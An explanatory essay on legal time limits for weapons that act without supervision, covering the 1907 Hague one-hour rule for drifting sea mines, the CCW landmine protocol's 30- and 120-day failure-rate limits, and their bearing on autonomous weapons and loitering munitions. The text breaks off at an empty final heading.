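# Time limits on weapons that act without supervision, from the 1907 sea-mine rules to loitering munitions

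## Weapons that go on acting after human control ends

Some weapons can still attack after the people who released them can no longer supervise or recall them. Sea mines and landmines are familiar examples, and some armed drones can now do the same. Since 1907 governments have tried to contain the danger by limiting how long such weapons may stay active. The first rule covered drifting sea mines, and later rules covered submunitions (the bomblets that a larger munition releases) and landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Diplomats are now drafting similar language for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention.

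A drifting mine floats without an anchor and explodes when a hull strikes it. The crew that laid it may be far away by then, and a ferry will set it off just as a warship would. Landmines scattered by shell, rocket or aircraft explode when a person or vehicle touches them or comes close. A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in striking it. With some models an operator picks the target, while others can attack on their own when their sensors detect something that matches a stored description.

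In all these cases a person releases the weapon, and the target or a sensor triggers the force later. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by that sequence. Under its definition, a human activates the weapon, which then applies force when sensor readings such as heat, weight, shape or movement match a generalized "target profile", for instance the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The paper counts mines and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, but not weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that somebody has already chosen. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute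 of International Relations also describes an anti-personnel mine as autonomous, in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it.

Governments have not settled which weapons the category covers. They are discussing it under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict mines and other weapons. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a description in September 2026, but Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it leaves key questions open, including which parts of a sensor network count as part of the weapon. Mines are useful precedents whatever the answer, because armies have used them with far less supervision than most other autonomous weapons. The ICRC observes that human operators watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that forces mostly use them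 where there are no civilians. Mines are the exception, and their humanitarian consequences led states to write special rules for them.

Someone who fires a rifle judges the target at the moment of firing, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore argues that the attack begins at activation, and that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period in which the weapon is active. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, but on its reading, the longer the weapon is active, the more events the commander has to foresee. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary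 service before the weapon strikes it, by which time a judgement that was sound at activation is out of date.

### How an active life ends

The active life of a weapon is the period in which it can still attack a target or a target can still set it off. A duration limit is a rule or setting that caps how long the weapon may operate autonomously. A weapon can stay active past its limit. For example, a treaty may allow a mine thirty days, but a mine with a faulty mechanism may stay active for years.

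Engineers can make a weapon's active life end automatically in several ways. The standard definitions come from a treaty on land mines, the CCW's *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996). The protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea, but its terms work well enough for them too. In self-destruction, an automatic mechanism built into or attached to the munition destroys it. In self-neutralization, a built-in automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it. In self-deactivation, the munition becomes inoperable because a component it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

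Self-destruction and self-neutralization both depend on a mechanism that must act at a set time, so a broken mechanism can leave a working weapon. Self-deactivation depends on a component running out, such as a battery, which will drain whether or not any other part works. This is why the CCW protocol uses self-deactivation as the back-up on scattered mines and self-destruction as the main method for the anti-personnel type. Self-deactivation is less precise, however, because batteries run out over a range of dates, while a timer is meant to act on a single date.

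A time limit also needs a starting point. A launch timer counts from release or activation, whatever happens afterwards, while a contact timer counts from the operator's last contact with the weapon or control over it. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines, as published by the U.S. Department of State, uses a contact timer, because its one-hour limit starts when the person who laid the mine "ceases to control" it. The 1996 landmine rules use a launch timer, which counts days from emplacement.

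A launch timer limits a weapon's total active time, while a contact timer starts when contact breaks and limits only the time without supervision. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at noon. A two-hour launch timer ends its active life at 2:00 p.m., whether or not the crew is still in touch with it. With a thirty-minute contact timer, if the radio link fails at 12:10 p.m., the weapon has until 12:40 p.m. If the link holds all afternoon, the contact timer never starts, and fuel or an operator's order has to end the flight. A designer who wants both limits can fit both timers and let whichever expires first end the mission.

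A weapon's end state is what it does when its time runs out. It may explode, become inert, land, return or crash. The end state deserves separate attention because it can be dangerous even when the timer works correctly. A mine that destroys itself on schedule endangers anyone standing beside it, and a drone that comes down when its time expires may come down on a road or a roof.

### Live explosive in an expired weapon

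Residual hazard is the danger that remains after a weapon's active life should have ended. The time limit may have failed, leaving the weapon able to attack, or it may have worked but left explosive in a weapon that can no longer find or respond to a target.

The 1907 convention already treats ending the threat to shipping and removing the mine as separate tasks. It requires a drifting mine to become "harmless" within the hour, but not to destroy itself. A mine with a disabled firing mechanism could satisfy that wording and still float with its charge inside. A separate article requires each power to do its utmost to remove its own mines at the close of the war.

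One prohibition in the CCW protocol makes sense only if a land mine can remain dangerous after it expires. The protocol forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when somebody tampers with it, if the device is designed so that it can function after the mine itself no longer can. The drafters evidently had in mind a mine that no longer responds to a footstep but still kills the person who tries to lift it. The protocol's reliability standard counts only the mines that still "function as a mine" after a set number of days, so a mine that has lost its battery but kept its explosive passes. The duty to clear minefields once active hostilities end is in another article.

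Loitering munitions are a third case. If one finds no target and is designed to land or crash, it stops searching when it comes down, but its warhead may be left in the wreckage. Whether the warhead is safe to approach depends on its own safety mechanism, which the flight timer may not control.

The nearest legal term for residual hazard is "explosive remnants of war", the subject of the CCW's Protocol V. The protocol's text, published by the UK government (2023), excludes mines, booby traps and certain other devices from its definition of explosive ordnance. An expired landmine therefore falls under different rules from an unexploded bomb, even though the two may be equally dangerous to a farmer.

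### Limits on time and other limits

Duration is one of several things that a commander or a treaty can restrict. The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 working draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), lists the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements as separate items, and deals with deactivation in another clause. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* similarly separates its recommendations on human supervision and timely deactivation from those on limiting targets, duration, area and scale.

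An example from the ICRC shows why limits on duration, area, number of attacks and target type need to be considered separately from one another and from a power of recall. A weapon's sensor responds to civilian buses because they resemble vehicles carrying enemy soldiers, and the weapon begins striking every bus over a wide area while its user has no way to deactivate it. A one-hour limit on duration would stop the strikes after an hour but would not protect a bus hit in the fifth minute. A limit on area would spare buses outside the boundary, and a cap on the number of attacks would stop the weapon after, say, two strikes. A limit on target type would address the cause more directly, provided that the sensor can distinguish permitted targets from buses. A power of recall would let the user stop the weapon, if the user notices the mistake and the order arrives.

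A time limit reduces exposure to an error without making the error less likely at any given moment. How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm happens. A landmine in an empty field may do no damage for a month and then injure a returning family, which a limit of a few weeks could prevent. But a fast weapon over a busy town could use up its ammunition well within any limit long enough to be militarily useful.

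A time limit on a moving weapon also limits the area it can reach. A weapon with top speed *v* can travel no farther than *vt* from its release point in time *t*, so the area within its reach is at most π(*vt*)². At 100 kilometres an hour, a half-hour limit allows a radius of 50 kilometres and an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. A one-hour limit doubles the radius and quadruples the area, to about 31,400 square kilometres. A time limit alone is therefore a very loose limit on where a fast drone can go, and most of the restriction has to come from a geographical boundary. A drifting mine's speed depends on the current. A landmine stays where it fell, so its time limit does not affect the size of the area at risk.

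The effect of a cap on the number of attacks likewise depends on the weapon. A cap does little to limit a single mine or loitering munition, which can strike only once, but it can limit a gun that fires repeatedly a good deal. It also does little to limit a field of a thousand mines unless it applies to the whole field.

Recall differs from all of these because it keeps a person in a position to react. A working paper before the CCW GGE (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate minimum requirements, but added that even they were "no panacea". It said that limits on task, timeframe, area and environment might reduce unpredictability to some extent. Setting a time limit means deciding in advance when the weapon will stop, in case nobody can stop it later. A time limit can therefore stand in for supervision, as it does in the landmine rules. UNODA, the United Nations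 disarmament office, summarizes those rules as allowing mines without self-destruction and self-deactivation only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas.

### Enforcement, reversal and verification

The protection a time limit gives depends on more than its length, including whether the limit can be enforced without a radio link. Recalling a weapon requires a communication channel, which an enemy has good reason to jam. A timer that starts at launch needs no channel, but it needs a clock that keeps running and a mechanism that acts when the time expires. A timer that starts when contact is lost must also detect the loss, which is harder when the link is intermittent or someone imitates the operator's signal.

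The CCW protocol defines self-deactivation as irreversible but does not include irreversibility in its definition of self-neutralization, so a neutralized mine could in principle meet the definition and still be repairable. Time limits set in software raise a similar problem, because an operator may want to extend a mission that is going well. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, but the draft does not address a human extending the time limit.

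The CCW protocol has no provision for outside inspection to verify the time limit on scattered mines. It requires the force that lays them to record the time of laying and the self-destruction period, but leaves compliance to national measures, reports and consultation between governments. The talks on autonomous weapons have not yet got even that far. In November 2026, as Anews reported, CCW states gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument, and whether it will be legally binding remains undecided.

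## The one-hour rule for drifting sea mines, 1907 to today

The first treaty limit on a weapon's active life grew out of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Both navies used mines, and hundreds drifted into the high seas, where they killed neutral sailors long after the war ended. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, a 1909 study that draws on the conference records, notes that some of these mines had never had an anchor, while others had broken loose from their moorings. The 1907 Hague peace conference adopted a separate rule for each kind.

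The delegate from China, which had been neutral in the war, told the conference that mines had destroyed a very considerable number of coasting vessels, fishing boats, junks and sampans, and that 500 to 600 people had died by China's own estimate. Two years after the war, his government was still equipping coastal vessels with gear to lift and destroy floating mines. He said that the Western world had never learned the details of the sinkings. Captain Ottley of the British navy pointed out that relatively few ships used those waters, and argued that mines would have caused a series of catastrophes if traffic had been as heavy as at Dover, Gibraltar or the entrance to the Baltic.

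Other governments were already worried. An American diplomatic paper of 1906, published by the Office of the Historian, called drifting mines a menace to all shipping in the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. It also relayed a report that Austria had a vessel ready to place floating mines in an enemy's path. Hansard (1907) records that in May 1907 a member of parliament asked whether the British delegates would try to confine mining to territorial waters. The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, replied that they would receive instructions on the point.

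### What the delegations wanted

The delegates argued about automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship strikes them. They left out observation mines, which an operator on shore fires through an electric wire, because these did not endanger peaceful shipping.

Britain's draft was the most restrictive. It would have banned unanchored contact mines and anchored mines that stayed dangerous after breaking loose. It would have confined mining to the belligerents' territorial waters, extended to ten miles off fortified naval ports. Britain also considered it desirable for contact mines to stop being dangerous "after a reasonable period". General Porter of the United States also proposed banning all unanchored contact mines.

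Germany wanted to be free to lay mines throughout the "theatre of war", which it defined to include waters where fighting might break out as the opposing forces approached each other. Its naval delegate, Admiral Siegel, argued that a blockading squadron might lie 20 miles or more offshore, beyond the reach of defenders who could mine only their territorial waters. Russia accepted the aim of safer mines but qualified each duty with "as far as possible" and asked for time to bring improved mines into service.

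These positions reflected national interests. Captain Castiglia, the Italian naval delegate, observed that mines gave states with weak navies a cheap defence, so a strict rule would disadvantage them more than Britain. According to the publisher's summary of Dunley's *Britain and the mine, 1900-1915*, British policy makers tried to limit the mine under international law, but mine warfare also offered the Royal Navy a solution to its most difficult strategic problem.

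### How an hour became the limit

The Italian delegation proposed the one-hour limit, under which unanchored mines would carry a device to make them harmless within an hour of being laid. Castiglia defended this as a compromise that would protect neutrals while letting a weak ship drop mines in the path of a stronger pursuer as a last resort. Japan proposed an amendment to the same effect, and Britain accepted it, although the British draft had banned unanchored mines altogether. Higgins's account includes no trial or calculation to support the one-hour figure.

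Siegel used the same chase to argue against the limit, saying that an hour was useless to a weak force that dropped unanchored mines while fleeing. He seems to have been wrong about a close pursuit, since a pursuer making 20 knots would reach the mines within the hour unless it was more than 20 nautical miles behind. His objection is stronger if the pursuer is slow, or if the fleeing force wants to close a stretch of sea for the rest of the day. For neutrals, however, the limit makes a great difference. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour, but one that stayed live for a month could drift more than 1,400.

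Germany's chief delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, then proposed banning all floating mines for five years, which suggests that Germany cared less about floating mines than about where it could lay anchored ones. Fifteen delegations voted for the ban, nine voted against, fourteen abstained and six were absent. The committee did not treat the result as conclusive, so it returned to the one-hour rule and passed it. The Spectator (1907) reported that Russia and Japan both wanted to ban all floating mines, but Higgins records them as supporting the draft article, which banned only those that stayed dangerous beyond the hour.

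The starting point of the hour changed during the negotiations. Under Italy's motion, the hour began when the mine was laid. Under the committee's September draft, it began when the party that laid the mine lost control of it, and the final text kept this starting point.

Anchored mines nearly received a numerical limit too. In August, the Colonist's *The Peace Convention* (1907) reported that Britain accepted and Germany resisted a Dutch proposal to allow anchored mines in the area of active operations if they became harmless in two hours. The September draft included such a rule, but by then the British delegate Sir Ernest Satow called the two-hour limit impracticable and objected that the article would let belligerents strew the high seas with mines. His motion to reject the article passed with 28 delegations in favour and none against.

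The limits on place disappeared as well. The committee approved a ban on laying anchored mines outside territorial waters by 15 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions, but later kept only articles that had won an absolute majority. Unanchored mines were easier to settle. *The Two Hague Conferences*, a contemporary account, reports that the smaller drafting committee had agreed unanimously that belligerents could use such mines anywhere, provided the mines became harmless within an extremely short time. A time limit let states agree on a common rule without resolving their disagreement about where to fight.

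### What the convention requires

*Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) sets four different conditions for when a weapon must become harmless:

| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | One hour at most after the person who laid it ceases to control it |
| Anchored contact mine that breaks loose | As soon as it breaks loose |
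| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark |
| Anchored contact mine still in place | "Within a limited time", with belligerents bound only to do their utmost |

Article 1 sets the first three conditions and prohibits navies from laying or using weapons that do not meet them. Article 3 sets the condition for anchored mines still in place, but gives no fixed time limit. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the belligerent must announce the danger zones to ship owners and governments as soon as military needs permit.

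The strength of Article 3 depends partly on the translation. In the United States government's edition, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), the English text requires belligerents to "do their utmost". The original French beside it reads "dans la mesure du possible", which Higgins translates as "as far as possible". The French wording makes it easier for a navy to argue that it had no suitable mechanism.

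Article 2 forbids mining an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". Higgins considered this futile, because a belligerent need only claim another object. Article 4 requires neutral states that mine their own coasts to take the same precautions as belligerents and to warn ship owners in advance. Article 5 requires each power to remove its own mines after the war, except those it anchored off the other side's coast. It must tell the other side where those are, and each side then clears its own waters.

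Article 6 lets a state that lacks suitable mines convert its stock "as soon as possible". The first draft had set a one-year deadline for unanchored mines. Satow later proposed one year for unanchored mines and three years for anchored ones, counted from ratification. His proposal won 17 votes to 9, with 10 abstentions, which fell short of the majority he needed. Higgins concluded that Article 6 in effect nullified Article 1, since a state could answer a neutral's complaint by pleading a lack of time or money.

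### How a sea mine expires

Designers can meet these requirements in several ways. On an unanchored mine, a clock or a part that dissolves slowly in seawater can let water into the case and sink the mine. A clock can also detonate the charge, or disconnect the firing mechanism and leave the mine afloat. A battery-powered mine will also stop working when its battery runs down, though rarely within an hour.

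A moored mine needs a different device, because its time limit starts only if the mine breaks loose, which may never happen. The pull of the mooring cable can hold a switch in its armed position, so that the mine becomes safe when the cable breaks. This switch may have to work after years in the sea, where salt water corrodes the metal and marine growth clogs the moving parts, whereas the clock on a drifting mine has to work once, within an hour of release.

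A flooded mine on the seabed no longer threatens a passing ship, but a trawler can still bring it up in a net with its charge inside. The convention's preamble refers to the security of peaceful navigation, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of ships on the surface.

### "Control" and "harmless" in hard cases

In Castiglia's example, a weak ship drops a contact mine in the path of its pursuer. Once the mine leaves the deck, the crew cannot steer it, disarm it or call it back. Their control ends at release, so the one-hour limit starts then. In this case, the Italian proposal and the final treaty set the same deadline.

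The hour starts when the crew that laid the mine loses control of it, so the deadline can be unclear if the ship stays nearby. A crew that is watching the mine and could sink it with gunfire might claim that it still controls the mine and that the hour has not begun. The convention does not define control, but its purpose supports a narrower reading, in which control means the practical ability to stop the mine from harming a neutral vessel. A crew two miles away at night does not have that ability. A drone that has lost its radio link raises the same question of when control ends.

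In the French text, the hour begins when the person who laid the mine "en aura perdu le contrôle" (will have lost control of it). "Lost" might suggest an accident, while the English "ceases to control" more clearly includes a crew that gives up control on purpose. The two versions should still lead to the same result, because a rule that covered only accidents would exempt almost every drifting mine.

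A simple mine also cannot detect whether anyone still controls it, but it can detect release or immersion and start a clock. A designer can therefore comply by using a timer that makes the mine expire one hour after release. Control cannot end before release, so the mine will always expire within the legal limit. This makes the rule easier to satisfy than its wording suggests, though the mine loses some active time that the treaty would have allowed.

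A moored mine may have a working safety switch when a navy lays it, but if the switch corrodes and a storm breaks the cable five years later, the mine drifts away live. Article 1 forbids laying anchored mines "which do not become harmless" on breaking loose. Read literally, this wording describes what the individual mine does, so the corroded mine does not comply. The rule for unanchored mines depends on how they are "constructed", so a defect that develops later need not make the original laying unlawful.

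A navy could reply that it can judge a mine only when laying it, and that this mine met the standard then. Russia's proposal would have supported that defence, because it required safe construction only "as far as possible". The conference left those words out of Article 1. It also set no permitted failure rate or testing standard and did not require inspection of mines in the water, so the treaty leaves it largely unclear how reliable a switch must be, or for how long.

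The rules also leave a gap for moored mines that drag their anchors. Such a mine may travel a long way across the seabed with its cable intact. It has not broken loose, so Article 1 does not require it to become harmless, and tension on the cable may keep its switch armed. Only the vague duties of Article 3 apply, although a ship that meets the mine outside the announced danger zone faces much the same risk as one that meets a drifting mine.

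The treaty requires a torpedo to become harmless when it has "missed its mark", but early torpedoes could not detect a miss. A torpedo could become harmless at the end of its run, for instance by sinking, though it might strike a different ship beyond the target before then.

### Who was bound, and for how long

Article 7 applies the convention only between its parties, and only if every belligerent in the war is a party, so if one belligerent has not joined, the others are not bound either. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, Germany, Britain and the United States ratified in November 1909, followed by France in 1910 and Japan in 1911. Russia did not sign, and Italy, which had proposed the one-hour limit, signed but never ratified.

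Several states also made reservations. The Dominican Republic and Siam exempted themselves from the one-hour rule. The Ottoman Empire refused to commit to technical improvements that were not yet generally known or to converting its existing mines, and it reserved its freedom of action in the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus. France and Germany rejected the restriction on mining commercial ports. A newspaper cable in *The Peace Conference* reported in October 1907 that the reservations of several powers nullified the most important provisions for those powers.

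Britain signed the treaty but declared that an act was not lawful just because the treaty did not mention it. Satow told the conference that neutrals' right to safe passage should take precedence over a belligerent's temporary use of the sea. Marschall replied that governments should avoid rules that military circumstances might make impossible to follow, because broken rules would weaken respect for the law. He trusted the conscience and good sense of naval officers instead. Higgins found this unconvincing, since no state relies on conscience alone to protect life and property at home.

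The convention itself had an unusual time limit. It came into force on 26 January 1910 for an initial seven years, and Article 12 committed the parties to reopen the subject six months before that period ended. That date fell in July 1916, during the First World War, and the third peace conference that might have improved the rules never met. The treaty remains in force because Article 11 keeps it in effect until a party denounces it, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no denunciations.

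### The record in the two world wars

Germany began laying mines as soon as the First World War reached the North Sea. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Anti-access for Sea Control* describes how the converted steamer *Königin Luise* laid a minefield outside territorial waters. British ships sank her, but one of her mines destroyed the cruiser HMS *Amphion* the next day. Britain's 1907 draft would have forbidden a minefield there, but the final convention did not, because the conference had abandoned its limits on where mines could be laid.

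On 23 August 1914 the British Admiralty accused Germany of scattering mines across ordinary trade routes. *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915) reproduces the Admiralty's statement, which claimed that the mines broke the Hague convention because they did not become harmless "after a certain number of hours". This was a wartime accusation by an enemy, and the Admiralty did not say whether the mines were anchored. That matters because the convention set no fixed deadline for anchored mines that stayed in place. In any case, the convention did not apply, under Article 7, because Russia was in the war.

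In September 1914 floating mines reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. Italy, still neutral, protested to Austria and invoked the convention, which Italy itself had never ratified. Governments were evidently willing to judge others by the 1907 rules before ratifying them.

Some British critics thought that the treaty had made matters worse by appearing to approve of contact mines. Thomas Gibson Bowles, a member of parliament and writer on international law, wrote to *The Times* that Satow had been unwise to vote for it. He denied that any convention could justify killing neutrals with hidden mines. Satow had tried to prevent that inference with his declaration, but a partial prohibition lets people argue that whatever it doesn't ban is permitted.

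Historians at the Naval History and Heritage Command conclude that neither the ban on mining solely against commerce nor the requirement for loose mines to become inert proved realistic. Their conclusion about loose mines concerns moored mines that broke adrift, so it doesn't show how often mines designed to drift became inert within the hour. Evidence on that is hard to gather because a mine that sank on time left nothing for a passing ship to report.

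The 1907 convention covers only automatic *contact* mines, so its wording does not reach the influence mines used in the Second World War, which need no collision. From 1939, Germany laid large numbers of magnetic mines, which respond to the magnetic field of a passing ship. Other navies also used magnetic mines, and both sides developed mines that respond to sound or to changes in water pressure. Many influence mines rest on the seabed without a mooring. Poland was not a party to the convention either, so Article 7 made the convention inapplicable from the first day of the war.

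Some wartime influence mines had clocks that disabled them after a set period, which was useful to navies that might want to use the same waters later. Navies set the clocks to suit their own plans, and a clock could run for weeks or months. The clocks are therefore poor evidence of whether the one-hour rule worked, but they show that a force may limit a mine's active life for its own benefit, even when no treaty requires it.

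### From the convention to the naval manuals

On a strict reading, the convention has not applied to any war since 1907. It has mainly influenced customary law (the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding) and the manuals that try to restate that law. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), written by lawyers and naval experts meeting under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, keeps the one-hour limit. It prohibits free-floating mines unless a belligerent directs them against a military objective and they become harmless within an hour after control over them is lost.

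The manual closes several gaps in the older text. Its rule on free-floating mines applies however they explode, so it covers influence mines as well as contact mines. For mines in general, it requires "effective neutralization" once they detach or control over them is otherwise lost. It also requires torpedoes to sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of their run, so a torpedo does not have to detect whether it has missed. It has no clause that releases everyone when one belligerent stays outside a treaty, and no open-ended period for converting old stock.

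The manual still does not define control, and it sets no fixed period after which a moored mine that is in its proper place must expire. It is not a treaty, so its authority depends on how far states accept its contents. There is some evidence that states are coming to treat its articles on mines as customary law, but practice since 1945 is sparse.

Naval doctrine has kept the one-hour limit for well over a century, although Italy offered it as a compromise with no recorded technical basis. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) states that anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break their moorings, and unanchored mines within an hour after loss of control. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), which the U.S. Naval War College published, also retains the one-hour limit.

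### Drifting mines in the Black Sea

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, drifting mines appeared in the western Black Sea. Turkish navy divers destroyed one near the Bosphorus on 26 March, and Turkish and Romanian teams dealt with two more on 28 March. Russia's security service had said a week earlier that about 420 Ukrainian mines had broken loose in a storm off Odesa and neighbouring ports. Ukraine rejected this and accused Russia of setting mines adrift deliberately.

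Different parts of the 1907 rules apply under the two accounts. If moored mines broke loose and stayed live, their safety switches had failed or they never had any. If someone released the mines without anchors, the one-hour limit applied, and any that were still live when they reached the Turkish or Romanian coast had far exceeded it. In both cases, the rules were meant to prevent the danger of live mines drifting so far.

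The Dutch Treaty Database lists neither Russia nor Ukraine as a party to the convention, so a legal complaint would have to rest on customary law. The complaint would also be difficult to prove. Markings may identify a mine's manufacturer, but they may not show who laid it, because both countries inherited Soviet weapons and Russia seized Ukrainian stocks in Crimea in 2014. A broken cable would support the explanation that a storm set the mine adrift, but it wouldn't show who laid the mine either. Divers usually destroy a drifting mine where they find it for their own safety, which also destroys evidence of whether its safety mechanism had worked.

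In December 2023 a cargo ship heading to a Ukrainian port on the Danube to load grain struck a mine, injuring members of the crew. The following month, Türkiye, Romania and Bulgaria agreed to form a joint naval group to find and clear mines, and it began operating in July 2024.

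## The 30-day and 120-day limits for scattered landmines

In 1996, governments revising the CCW's landmine protocol accepted that some timers would fail and wrote the permitted failure rates into the treaty, which the drafters of the 1907 convention had not done. The revised text, Amended Protocol II, came into force on 3 December 1998, and the United Nations treaty record for the CCW lists 106 parties.

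The strictest limits apply to "remotely delivered" mines, which artillery, rockets, mortars or aircraft scatter from a distance. Soldiers who lay mines by hand can map each one and fence off the field, but a gun crew several kilometres away knows only roughly where its mines have landed, and enemy troops may hold the ground. The CCW protocol therefore requires only an estimated area, normally defined by its corner points, and markings on the ground "when feasible". It also requires advance warning if the mines may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Civilians may know so little about where the mines are that their safety depends heavily on when the mines stop working.

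### From a deadline to a failure rate

Article 6 prohibits remotely delivered anti-personnel mines that do not meet the standards in the protocol's Technical Annex. Manufacturers must design and build the mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature so that, with both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand will still "function as a mine" 120 days after emplacement.

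Because of the phrase "designed and constructed", the standard applies to the product rather than to any particular minefield. A manufacturer can reasonably blame chance if 12 mines in a field of 100 fail to self-destruct, but chance is a very poor explanation for 1,200 failures in 10,000, which probably point to a fault in the design, production or storage. The protocol does not prescribe a test, a sample size or a range of temperatures and storage times. Each government decides what evidence is enough, although proving a rate of one in a thousand takes a great many tests.

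The word "activated" also narrows the count. A mine that breaks on landing and never arms is not activated, so it does not count as a failure, even though its explosive is still on the ground. And because the limits are proportions, an army that scatters ten times as many mines may leave ten times as many live ones behind.

### What the limits allow for 10,000 mines

If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate, the limits allow up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct by day 30 and up to 10 to still function at day 120. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them.

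Under the protocol, self-destruction may fail in at most 10% of mines, and both self-destruction and the back-up may fail in at most 0.1%. If self-destruction fails in the full 10%, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of those mines.

If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up is no more likely to fail in a mine with a broken timer than in any other mine. The manufacturer can then measure the two failure rates separately and multiply them. A better self-destruction mechanism leaves room for a worse back-up:

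| Self-destruction failures | Mines left at day 30, out of 10,000 | Highest back-up failure rate that meets the 120-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |

In the last row, the back-up could fail every time without breaking the numerical limit, though the protocol would still require a back-up. The table assumes that no mine self-destructs late. A mine whose slow timer sets it off on day 40 counts as a failure at day 30 but not at day 120.

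Multiplying the two failure rates gives too low a figure if one cause can disable both mechanisms. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, and that 50 of these have a manufacturing defect that also disabled the back-up. All 50 are still live at day 120. Among the other 950, a back-up that fails 1% of the time leaves 9 or 10 more. The total is about 60 live mines, six times the limit.

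Testing the two mechanisms separately would largely miss a defect that disables both. The tests would show self-destruction failing in 10% of mines and the back-up failing in about 1.5%. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 15 live mines in 10,000, when the actual number is 60. To find the defect, a manufacturer has to test both mechanisms in the same mines. To meet the limit, such a defect can affect no more than one mine in a thousand, however reliable the mechanisms are otherwise. In the worst case, the back-up fails in every mine whose timer fails, and 1,000 of the 10,000 mines stay live.

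Some shared causes are harmless. If one battery powers both the self-destruction mechanism and the sensor that fires the mine, a dead battery disables both, so the mine cannot destroy itself or be set off by a victim. That mine counts against the 10% limit but not against the limit of one in a thousand. The dangerous causes, such as a design error or a bad production batch, stop the timer but leave the rest of the mine working. A bad batch may also end up in a single minefield, so the people living nearby could face many more live mines than average.

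### Hand-laid mines and anti-vehicle mines

The numerical limits apply to only some of the mines that the CCW protocol covers:

| Mine | Must it expire? | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Yes | 10% at 30 days, one in 1,000 at 120 days |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel mine outside a marked area | Yes | The same |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel mine inside a fenced, marked and monitored area | No | None |
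| Scattered anti-vehicle mine | "To the extent feasible" | None |
| Hand-laid anti-vehicle mine | No | None |

A force that relies on fences must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area to another state's forces that agree to maintain the protections. But if the enemy drives it out, the protocol releases it from maintaining the fences and clearing the mines until it regains control. The force that captures the ground must then protect civilians "to the maximum extent feasible". This is a serious weakness, because a defender is quite likely to lose a border minefield in the war it laid the mines for. The fences may then fall into disrepair while mines without timers remain live.

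The protocol also has a short exemption for anti-personnel weapons that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians away.

For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol calls for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with self-deactivation as a back-up. The mine should stop functioning when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was laid. The force that laid it would normally judge when that is, and could decide that the purpose lasts for years. Governments may have accepted this weaker rule because a person on foot is less likely to set off an anti-vehicle mine, although a tractor, a bus or an aid lorry can set one off.

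States that could not meet the anti-personnel standard at once could defer it when they joined, but only for mines made before the protocol came into force. The deferral could last up to nine years from that date, until December 2007. A deferring state had to minimize its use of non-compliant mines as far as feasible. Its scattered mines had to self-destruct or self-deactivate, and its hand-laid mines outside marked areas had to at least self-deactivate. It could keep using mines that failed the standard under these conditions, but could not export them. Belarus made a declaration under the deferral clause in March 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, which left it less than four years of deferral. The 1907 convention had set no final date for converting old sea mines.

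In the early 2000s, CCW states tried to agree on firmer rules for anti-vehicle mines. By 2006 the coordinator of the talks had revised an earlier draft by the Finnish ambassador Markku Reimaa to seek consensus. The coordinator's report lists "detectability" and "active life" as the most controversial issues. Active life was difficult because a state that relies on minefields to hold a long border may want them to last for years, and replacing an old stock with timed mines costs money. The CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement, and the review conference of November 2006 ended without a new protocol. About two dozen states, including the United States, declared that they would follow limits of this kind as national policy instead.

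### Does expiry make a mine acceptable?

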